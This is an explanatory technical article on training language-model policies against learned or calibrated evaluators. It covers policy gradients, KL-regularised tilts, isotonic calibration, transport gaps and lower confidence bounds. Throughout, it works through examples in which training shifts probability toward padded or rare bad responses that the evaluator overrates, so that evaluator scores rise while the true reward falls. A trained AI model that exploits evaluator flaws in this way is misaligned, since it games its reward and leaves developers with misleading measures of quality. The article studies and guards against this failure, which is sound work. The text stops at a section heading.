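# Training a policy against a learned evaluator: calibrated rewards, exploitation and lower confidence bounds

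## Policy gradients, learned evaluators and calibration

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by repeatedly having it write responses, giving each response a numerical reward, and adjusting the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The true reward, which developers want to raise, is often something like an expert's judgement, which is too expensive to obtain for every response in a training run. Developers therefore use a learned evaluator, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. They can calibrate the evaluator on a small number of labels, each a measurement of the true reward on one response, so that its scores are right on average. But the calibration applies to the policy that wrote the labelled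 responses, and training then changes that policy.

### From human comparisons to LLM judges

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, with human judgements as the agents' only information about the goal. Using human feedback directly as the reward would have been impractical, because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and a neural network called the reward model learned to predict their choices. It used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' rewards. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the agent on the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's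 interactions. The researchers found that continuing to collect comparisons during training prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Developers of language models adopted the same design, with a reward model that scores whole responses. Many now use an LLM judge instead, a general language model with written instructions for grading, mainly because it is cheaper. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still being updated, Lambert (2025) estimates that one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, and one from a model such as GPT-4o less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has more noise and less bias than AI feedback. This matters in training because averaging over more responses reduces noise but not bias.

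### The policy gradient

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The expected reward on one prompt is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, is $\sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Nobody can compute this sum, which runs over every possible text. The chain rule gives a way round: since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ by $\pi \nabla \log \pi$, and the sum becomes an average over the policy's own responses:

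$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. A few sampled responses are enough to estimate it. It contains no derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a person, a program or another model.

The estimate is noisy. If every response to a prompt earns between 0.8 and 0.9, each sample pushes its own probability up, and the useful information lies in the small differences between the pushes. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, a number that does not depend on the response. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because

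$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A natural baseline is the policy's average reward on the prompt. The reward minus that average is the advantage. A small update on a single sampled response makes that response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues build a training method on this fact in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They assume that much of the harm from a faulty evaluator comes from flipped advantage signs, where the update reinforces a response that it should have suppressed.

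The baseline argument implies that an evaluator yields the same expected gradient as a perfect one if it overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount. Errors distort the expected gradient only when they differ between responses to the same prompt.

### PPO and GRPO

The most common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of an update. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a separate value network, usually about as large as the policy, predicts the reward still to come at each token and so supplies the baseline. PPO also takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses. The policy drifts away from the version that wrote the batch, and PPO tracks the drift through the ratio $\rho$ of a token's new probability to its old one. It maximises the average of

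$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token with negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value network. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the baseline is their average reward. Suppose four responses earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so they differ from it by 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, about 0.25, to give roughly 1.6, 0, −0.4 and −1.2. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Lambert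 explains that dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards barely vary. When a learned evaluator supplies the rewards, such small variations may be mostly error, and the division still enlarges them.

### The KL penalty and the exponential tilt

Training on an imperfect evaluator usually includes a charge for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the policy as it was before this training began. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the new policy often writes things that the old one rarely wrote. The objective for each prompt becomes

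$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of movement. This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. This optimum is the exponential tilt: the starting policy, reweighted by the exponential of the scaled reward.

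In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The starting policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the evaluator scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0. The odds of B against A start at 1 to 9, and the tilt multiplies them by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of B rises only to 0.15. With $\beta = 0.25$ it reaches 0.45, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches 0.94.

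The formula treats correct and mistaken scores alike. Suppose the evaluator is right about A, but B's true reward is 0.3. At $\beta = 0.25$ the evaluator's average score still rises from 0.55 to 0.73, while the average true reward falls from 0.48 to 0.41. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the evaluator's score after the true reward has stopped rising or has begun to fall. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns higher evaluator scores even on new prompts, but the evaluator's score is the wrong target.

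In a statistical survey, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) attribute the problem to where the reward model's errors fall. A reward model can be accurate on average over the responses in its training data and still be wrong on the responses that optimisation steers the policy towards, some of which were rare or absent in that data. *DeepSeekMath* describes the KL penalty as the standard protection. The protection is only partial, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves whether or not the evaluator is right about the direction. According to Lambert, many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the penalty as developers moved to rewards that a program can verify.

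### Calibrating scores to the true reward

Raw scores have no fixed unit. Comparisons determine a reward model's output only up to an added constant, and a judge's 8 out of 10 need not correspond to an expert's 0.8. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) convert judge scores into estimates of true reward. They aim to measure finished policies cheaply rather than train new ones, but the same conversion can supply a training reward. They label a small share of one policy's responses and fit a function from score to label. The simplest version uses isotonic regression, which picks the non-decreasing function that minimizes the sum of squared differences from the labels.

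The computation first sorts the labelled responses by score. Wherever a higher score comes with a lower label, it pools the neighbours and gives each of them the pool's average. It repeats this until the values never decrease as the score rises. The table shows an invented sample of six responses.

| Judge's score | Label (true reward) | Calibrated reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
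| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The labels and the calibrated rewards both average exactly 0.5. The two averages always match because each pool receives the average of its own labels and so keeps its total. For new responses from the same policy, the match is approximate and improves with more labels.

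The last column holds the residual, the true reward minus the calibrated reward. The average residual under a policy is the transport gap, which equals the error in that policy's estimated average reward. The residuals sum to zero on the labelled sample, but they might not under another policy, even on identical prompts, because that policy may write in a style that the judge overrates. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking each policy with new labels.

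Errors on individual responses can also cancel to give a zero average, as in the table, and still change the policy gradient. A calibration function that never decreases cannot reverse the judge's ranking. If the judge scores a long, empty answer above a short, correct one, applying such a function to the score alone can at best give them equal scores.

### Another meaning of "reward calibration"

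*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase in a different sense, which concerns the confidence a model states in words. A model is well calibrated in this sense if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The researchers attached random confidence ratings to identical responses and scored them with reward models. One widely used reward model, ArmoRM, scored the high-confidence copy of a good response above the low-confidence copy in 2,884 cases and below it in 89, so training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding confident.

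Leng and colleagues tested two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model so that high stated confidence raises the score of a good response and lowers the score of a bad one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the response with its confidence statement removed, $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and $w$ is a weight, set to 2. High confidence therefore raises the reward for responses that score above the recent average and lowers it for those that score below. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M reduced the calibration error of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary PPO. Neither method needs labels of the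 true reward or ties the evaluator's score to the average true reward.

### Lower confidence bounds

A calibrated average is still an estimate from limited data. A lower confidence bound subtracts a margin from the estimate, chosen so that the bound falls below the true value with a stated probability over repeated samples. Suppose experts label 400 randomly chosen responses from a policy, with an average reward of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the average is $0.30/\sqrt{400} = 0.015$, and the 95% lower bound is $0.62 - 1.645 \times 0.015$, or about 0.595. A developer who requires an average of at least 0.60 could not yet conclude that the policy meets it.

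If calibrated scores replace most of the labels, the margin must also account for uncertainty in the calibration curve, since a different small set of labels would have produced a different curve. Landesberg and Narayan add the curve's variance to the variance of the mean score. With the same spread of 0.30 among the calibrated scores and a standard error of 0.02 from the curve, the combined standard error is 0.025 and the bound drops to about 0.58. This wider margin still covers only sampling error, not a transport gap, which can shift the whole estimate for a new policy no matter how many responses the judge has scored.

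A lower bound on a policy's average reward is a poor guide to the reward of any one response. If the rewards in the example are normally distributed, a single new response has a 95% chance of exceeding only $0.62 - 1.645 \times 0.30$, or about 0.13. More labels tighten the bound on the average but do not reduce the spread of individual rewards.

Bounds on single responses are used differently, during training. Liu and colleagues describe an objective that replaces each estimated reward $\hat r(x,y)$ with $\hat r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$, where $s$ measures the uncertainty about that response and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Optimising such a lowered estimate is called pessimism. It changes the expected policy gradient only because $s$ varies between responses. Subtracting the same margin from every reward would act as a baseline and leave the expected gradient unchanged.

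## A three-response example: calibrated reward against true reward

The difference between the calibrated policy gradient and the true one has an exact formula. A prompt with only three possible responses shows how this difference can ruin a training run, and what kind of training it does not harm.

### The gradient of the transport gap

A developer fits the calibrated reward $\hat r(x,y)$ on labelled responses from the starting policy and then holds it fixed. Write $\delta(x,y)$ for the residual $r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)$ and $G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\delta(x,y)]$ for the transport gap. In training, what matters is how the gap changes as the policy moves. The policy gradient formula holds for any fixed reward, so one can apply it to $r$ and to $\hat r$ and subtract:

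$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[r] - \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\hat r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\delta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta G(\theta).$$

The error in the calibrated gradient is the gradient of the transport gap. Calibration makes the gap zero at the starting policy, but its gradient there can still be large.

The gradient of the gap is zero only if the residuals are uncorrelated with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) proved that a learned approximation to the reward gives the exact policy gradient when its residuals meet this condition. It also showed that they do when the approximation is linear in $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ and fitted by least squares to the current policy's samples.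 A developer who calibrates an LLM judge fits a function of the judge's score instead, and that fit does not enforce the condition.

### Three responses with separate parameters

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response b is a poor answer, and the evaluator scores it 0. Response g is a good answer, and the evaluator scores it 1. Response p is padded with empty text, and the evaluator also scores it 1.

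| Response | Score | True reward | Starting probability | Calibrated reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| g | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 | +0.08 |
| p | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.82 | −0.72 |

With unlimited labels, the calibrated reward for a score of 1 is the average true reward of g and p, weighted by how often the starting policy writes them: $(0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1)/0.50 = 0.82$. The starting policy's average true reward and average calibrated reward are both 0.51, so its transport gap is zero.

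Each response now has its own parameter, a logit $z_y$, and $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{z_y}$. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $z_y$ is the response's probability times its advantage.

| Logit | True gradient | Calibrated gradient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | −0.1550 | −0.1550 | 0 |
| g | +0.1755 | +0.1395 | +0.0360 |
| p | −0.0205 | +0.0155 | −0.0360 |

Each difference equals the response's probability times its residual, consistent with the identity. The true gradient lowers the logit of p, but the calibrated gradient raises it.

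The two gradients still point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98, because both mostly shift probability from b to g. A small step along the calibrated gradient therefore raises the true reward. *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?* (2026) analyzes the general case by rescaling the surrogate's gradient to match the true one as closely as possible and measuring the remaining mismatch. A step on the surrogate improves the true objective if the rescaled gain exceeds this mismatch plus the effect of curvature over the length of the step. In the example, the best multiplier is 1.10, and the mismatch is about a fifth as long as the true gradient.

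With separate logits, continued training corrects the mistake. The gradient on a logit is proportional to the response's probability, so the logit of g rises faster than that of p. If training follows the exact calibrated gradient in small steps, the probability of p climbs to about 0.051 and then falls towards zero, while the average true reward approaches 0.9. This outcome depends on g starting out more common than p. If g and p instead start at probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30, a score of 1 calibrates to 0.42, which is still higher than the reward for b. The average calibrated reward and average true reward both start at 0.31, but the logit of p now rises faster than that of g. In the long run, the average calibrated reward approaches 0.42 while the average true reward falls to 0.10.

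### One shared parameter

A language model has no separate parameter for each response. An update that makes one text more likely also changes the probability of texts that resemble it. The simplest model of this has a single parameter $t$ and gives each response a feature $f(y)$, which might measure how elaborate the response is:

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{t f(y)}, \qquad f(b) = 0,\; f(g) = 1,\; f(p) = 2.$$

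Raising $t$ favours g over b, and p over both. The table uses the original starting probabilities.

| $t$ | Probability of b | Probability of g | Probability of p | Calibrated average | True average | Transport gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.59 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.51 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.35 | −0.46 |

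The true average peaks at 0.59 near $t = 1.04$, where over-optimisation begins. As $t$ grows further, the calibrated average tends to 0.82 and the true average to 0.10. New labels from the policy at $t = 2$ would reveal the problem, either through a statistical test of the average residual or through a lower confidence bound computed before release. Averages over labels from the starting policy cannot reveal it, because the calibration is exact at $t = 0$.

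The derivative of an average reward with respect to $t$ is the covariance between the reward and the feature. At $t = 0$ it is 0.1705 for the calibrated reward and 0.1345 for the true reward, so the gap has a slope of −0.036. Early updates here raise the true reward, but the calibrated reward overstates the gain by about a quarter. If the feature were more extreme, with $f(p) = 10$, the slopes would be about +0.29 for the calibrated reward and −0.03 for the true one. Even the first step would then lower the true reward, although the transport gap would still be zero at the start.

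Why does p gain so much from training when it is so rare? Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive a formula for how fast each logit moves when every response has a feature vector $\phi(y)$ and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the parameters. Under continuous gradient ascent, the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y) A(y) \|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z) A(z)\, \langle \phi(z), \phi(y) \rangle,$$

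where $A$ is the advantage. The first term comes from the response itself, and the sum comes from other responses with related features. For p at $t = 0$, the calibrated reward gives a first term of $0.05 \times 0.31 \times 4 = 0.062$ and a contribution from g of $0.45 \times 0.31 \times 2 = 0.279$. More than 80% of the push towards p therefore comes from the high reward of g.

The true reward also raises the logit of p at first, because g contributes +0.351 and p only −0.082. But training on the true reward would stop at $t = 1.04$, where the growing loss from p cancels the gain from replacing b with g. The calibrated average keeps increasing with $t$. A KL penalty gives training on the calibrated reward a stopping point, but that point depends on the penalty's weight $\beta$ and not on the true reward of p. With $\beta = 0.34$ the optimum is at about $t = 1$, close to the optimum for the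 true reward. With $\beta = 0.084$ it is at about $t = 2$, where the true average has dropped back to its starting level.

The condition of Sutton and colleagues leads to an alternative reward, a least-squares line fitted to the true rewards as a function of $f$ and weighted by the starting probabilities. The line predicts 0.30 for b, 0.68 for g and 1.07 for p, though p's true reward is 0.10. Its mean squared error is 0.073, against 0.029 for the calibrated reward, but at $t = 0$ it gives exactly the right slope, 0.1345. The developer would have to refit the line with new labels as the policy moves, because by $t = 1$ the old line gives a slope of 0.16 when the true slope is below 0.01.

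### Training that changes only the mix of scores

The calibration stays exact under one kind of change. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the new policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its score $S(y)$:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, w(S(y)).$$

All responses with the same score receive the same factor, so their probabilities relative to each other do not change. Their average true reward under the new policy is

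$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r \mid S = s] = \frac{\sum_{y:\,S(y)=s} \pi_0(y)\, w(s)\, r(y)}{\sum_{y:\,S(y)=s} \pi_0(y)\, w(s)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid S = s],$$

because $w(s)$ cancels. The last expression is the calibrated reward, if the developer calibrated on this prompt with enough labels. Averaging over scores shows that the true and calibrated averages agree under the new policy too. The result holds for any function $w$, however far it moves the policy.

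The exponential tilt has this form, with $w(s) = e^{\hat r(s)/\beta}$. In the example, it multiplies the odds of a score of 1 by $e^{0.62/\beta}$ and leaves g nine times as probable as p. At $\beta = 0.34$, both averages are 0.73, while the shared-parameter policy, trained on the same reward with the same penalty, reaches a true average of 0.59. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probabilities of g and p under the tilt approach 0.9 and 0.1, and both averages approach 0.82. No policy that reweights by this score can do better, although one that could separate g from p would reach 0.9.

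Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score, also reweights by score alone if it breaks ties at random. So does the natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in the policy's distribution, if each response has its own logit. Each step then multiplies every probability by the exponential of a scaled advantage and renormalises. The ordinary policy gradient does not reweight by score alone even with separate logits, because it changes the logits of common responses faster than those of rare responses with the same score.

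### What breaks the guarantee in practice

One can also write the transport gap as an average over the starting policy's responses:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\, \delta(y)\right].$$

Under exact calibration, the residuals average to zero at each score, so the gap is zero when the ratio depends only on the score. Shared parameters usually make the ratio depend on other features too. In the example, the ratio also depends on $f$, which differs between g and p even though they have the same score.

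A developer can respond by calibrating on more than the score. Multicalibration requires the residuals to average to zero when weighted by each function in a class, instead of only at each score. A theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) bounds a predictor's error on a new distribution in terms of how well that class can approximate the ratio between the new distribution and the old. In the example, a calibration that used both the score and a measure of padding would assign 0.9 to g and 0.1 to p, and the two averages would then agree at every $t$. However, the developer has to guess the relevant feature in advance and have labelled examples of it. Response length is an obvious candidate, and Landesberg and Narayan include it in their recommended calibration.

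Pooling many prompts into one calibration curve also introduces error. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, one easy and one hard. On the easy prompt, 80% of responses score 1 and have a true reward of 0.8, while the other 20% score 0 and have a true reward of 0.9. On the hard prompt, 20% score 1 and have a true reward of 0.2, while the other 80% score 0 and have a true reward of 0.3. On both prompts, the responses that score 0 are better. But scores of 1 come mostly from the easy prompt, so the pooled calibration assigns 0.68 to a score of 1 and 0.42 to a score of 0. The calibrated and true averages both start at 0.55. If the policy learns to write only responses that score 1, the calibrated average rises to 0.68 and the true average falls to 0.50.

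This example exaggerates a pattern in actual judge scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Across all responses, the scores' correlation with the reference labels was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the correlation to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. The study measured selection, not training, but a policy gradient also depends on differences between responses to the same prompt.

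Labels can also be too scarce where they matter most. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that occurs even when training reaches the exact tilt. In its model, one good output has a true reward of 0 and an evaluator score of 0, while a set of rare bad outputs has a true reward of −1 and a positive score. Suppose that this score is 1 and that the starting policy writes a bad output once in 1,000 responses. The evaluator's average error is then only 0.002, and there is a 61% chance that 500 labeled responses include no bad output. If the developer keeps the evaluator's score wherever labels are missing, a tilt with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to 96%.

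Outside the range of labelled scores, isotonic regression repeats the fitted value at the nearest labelled score. If all 500 labels had fallen on the good output, the fitted reward would be 0 everywhere, and training would leave the bad outputs as rare as before. This is an advantage over a straight line, which would continue to assign more reward to higher scores. The constant can still be far from the true reward, and if the policy has shared parameters, training that increases reward elsewhere may also move it into the unlabelled range.

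### How calibration changes an update

Calibration can shift the scores, stretch or compress them, transform them nonlinearly, or merge neighbouring values. A shift acts as a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It also cancels in the exponential tilt, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. The same cancellation appears in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) for natural-gradient steps. If a judge overscores every response by the same amount, correcting it therefore improves the estimate of a policy's value without changing what the policy learns.

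The slope of the calibration sets the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. In the example, the raw scores of b and g differ by 1 and their calibrated rewards by 0.62. With $\beta = 0.5$, tilting on the raw scores raises the share of responses scoring 1 from 50% to 88%, and tilting on the calibrated rewards raises it to 78%. Keeping the raw scores and dividing $\beta$ by 0.62 would have the same effect as calibrating. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which largely removes the slope. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula with a small constant added to the standard deviation, so the slope does not cancel quite exactly.

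Random errors in a pass-or-fail reward also produce an offset and a slope. If a checker passes a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and fails a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the expected reward is $\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r$. With rates of 10% and 20%, the useful signal shrinks to 70%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives this factor for the gradient of Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division in ordinary GRPO does not restore the signal, because random errors keep the rewards spread out. If half the answers are correct, the standard deviation stays at about 0.50. Correcting for estimated error rates raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. The correction relies on constant error rates, so it would not help with a response like p, which the evaluator overrates every time.

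A nonlinear calibration curve can change the sign of a response's advantage without changing the ranking. In the earlier isotonic example, scores of 6, 7 and 9 calibrate to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85. The middle response's raw score is below the group average of 7.33, but its calibrated score is above the group average of 0.58. An update would suppress this response if it used the raw scores and reinforce it if it used the calibrated ones.

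Isotonic regression also creates flat steps. In the same example, scores of 8 and 9 both map to 0.85, so a group of responses with only those scores all receive the same reward and contribute nothing to the gradient. This is useful if the difference between 8 and 9 was noise, but it discards information if the judge was right. Pass-or-fail rewards have the same limitation, since they cannot favour one correct answer over another. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) proposes restoring a difference between correct answers with a bonus computed from their gradients and those of a set of anchor responses.

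Many judges give different responses the same score, which produces flat steps even before calibration. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties. A calibration that depends only on the score cannot separate tied responses. Landesberg also had the judge compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly, which reduced ties from 60% to 4%. When two responses had tied on separate scores but the reference labels favoured one, the direct comparison picked the favoured response 78.5% of the time.

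## Which evaluator errors matter to policy gradient: the Princeton analysis of 2026

Two evaluator errors of the same size can have opposite effects on training. The error in any one update is the gradient of the transport gap, but early updates determine which responses later ones reinforce. Shang and colleagues at Princeton analyse whole training runs. They call an error harmful if it slows or reverses the growth of the true reward, benign if it makes almost no difference, and beneficial if it makes the true reward grow faster than training on the true reward itself would.

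### The setting

The theory covers a single prompt with a finite set of responses, each with a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$. Training has no KL penalty and follows the exact gradient in continuous time, which approximates many small steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of training time corresponds to ten steps.

In the logit formula from the previous section, each response $z$ contributes $\pi(z)\, A(z)\, \langle \phi(z), \phi(y) \rangle$ to the rate at which the logit of $y$ changes. The probability gives common responses more weight, the advantage determines whether $z$ raises or lowers its own logit, and the inner product determines how much of that effect carries over to $y$. If the feature vectors are orthonormal (length one and perpendicular to each other), only $y$'s own term remains, as with separate logits.

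### Low scores and rare responses

Suppose the evaluator gives a poor response 0.3 instead of 0.1 when the policy's average score is 0.5. The response's advantage is negative either way, so its own term in the gradient lowers its logit. Under exact gradient ascent, the average score never falls, because its rate of change is the squared length of the gradient. A response that starts below the average therefore stays below it, and such an error in its score usually does little harm.

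There are two exceptions. If the underrated response is the best one, the policy will not learn it. A low-scoring response can also gain probability by resembling a high-scoring one, as the padded response did in the earlier example.

Errors on rare responses are benign for a limited time. Let $Z$ be the set of responses that the evaluator scores wrongly, $\Delta$ its largest error and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on the evaluator with one trained on the true reward. Up to time $T$, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided that

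$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

The exponent comes from two steps of the proof. With rewards between −1 and 1, no logit can move faster than $2B^2$, so the probability of $Z$ grows by a factor of at most $e^{4B^2T}$. The two gradients differ only through $Z$, but this small difference leads the policies to different parameters. That separation can then grow by a factor of up to $e^{6B^2T}$.

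This condition is demanding. With $B = \Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the starting probability must be below about one in a million for a run of length 1, and below about four in a hundred billion for a run of length 2. Each further unit of time divides the limit by 22,000. The bound assumes the worst case, so many rare errors will stay harmless for longer, but strong optimisation can reach them, as it did in the earlier model with rare bad outputs.

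Experiments with faulty program tests show that common errors can be harmless too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with a checker that passes some wrong answers and fails some correct ones. It predicts that wrong answers disappear over training if the checker passes correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and become more common if the reverse holds. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction with weak but still informative test suites. The share of wrong programs that passed drifted down in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two, where the theory predicts an eventual decline. The prediction depends on average error rates, which can hide a systematic fault. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a policy can exploit such a fault if it triggers the fault often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

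### Underrating a mediocre response

The most surprising result concerns responses that are better than average but not the best. Shang and colleagues illustrate it with five responses that have orthonormal features. One is excellent, with a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05. One is mediocre, with a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.50. The other three are bad, each with a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.15.

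The average true reward starts at 0, so the advantages of the excellent and mediocre responses are 1 and 0.8. But the mediocre response is ten times as common, so its logit rises eight times as fast. If a faulty evaluator scores the mediocre response at −1 and everything else correctly, the average score starts at −0.90, and only the excellent response has a positive advantage. Solving the equations numerically for both cases gives the following results.

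| Training time | True reward: probability of excellent response | True reward: average | Faulty evaluator: probability of excellent response | Faulty evaluator: average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.60 | 12% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.70 | 59% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.76 | 95% | 0.93 |

At time 10, training on the true reward is still ahead, because it has quickly replaced bad responses with the mediocre one. It then stalls. As the average true reward approaches 0.8, the advantage of the excellent response shrinks towards 0.2, and the update multiplies this advantage by the response's probability, which is less than 1% and keeps falling to about 0.02% before it recovers. The average true reward passes 0.9 after about 17 units of time with the faulty evaluator, and after more than 30,000 with the true reward.

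The theorem behind the example compares how long the two runs take to bring the average true reward close to the maximum. If the excellent response starts with probability $q$, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times $q^{-14/13}$. Training on an evaluator that gives the mediocre response the minimum reward takes at most a constant times $q^{-1}$. The ratio of these bounds grows without limit as $q$ shrinks, but slowly. Making $q$ a million times smaller only about triples it. For the rewards in the example, the proof requires $q$ to be below about one in a million and the bad responses to start with a combined probability of 4% to 8%. The example meets neither condition, but training on the true reward still stalls, so the effect is not limited to the cases the theorem covers.

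Whether underrating mediocre responses helps depends on the features. If the feature vectors of the excellent and mediocre responses have a negative inner product, reinforcing the mediocre response suppresses the excellent one. Training on the true reward then stalls for longer, and from some starting policies it never escapes the stall. If the inner product is positive, the excellent response can become more likely along with the mediocre one, so training on the true reward need not stall, and underrating can do damage. Shang and colleagues prove that if the two responses are similar enough and the evaluator scores the mediocre one low enough, the policy never comes close to the best reward. Mediocre and excellent answers to the same prompt often have much in common, so one cannot assume that underrating the mediocre ones will help.

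### Overrating a poor response

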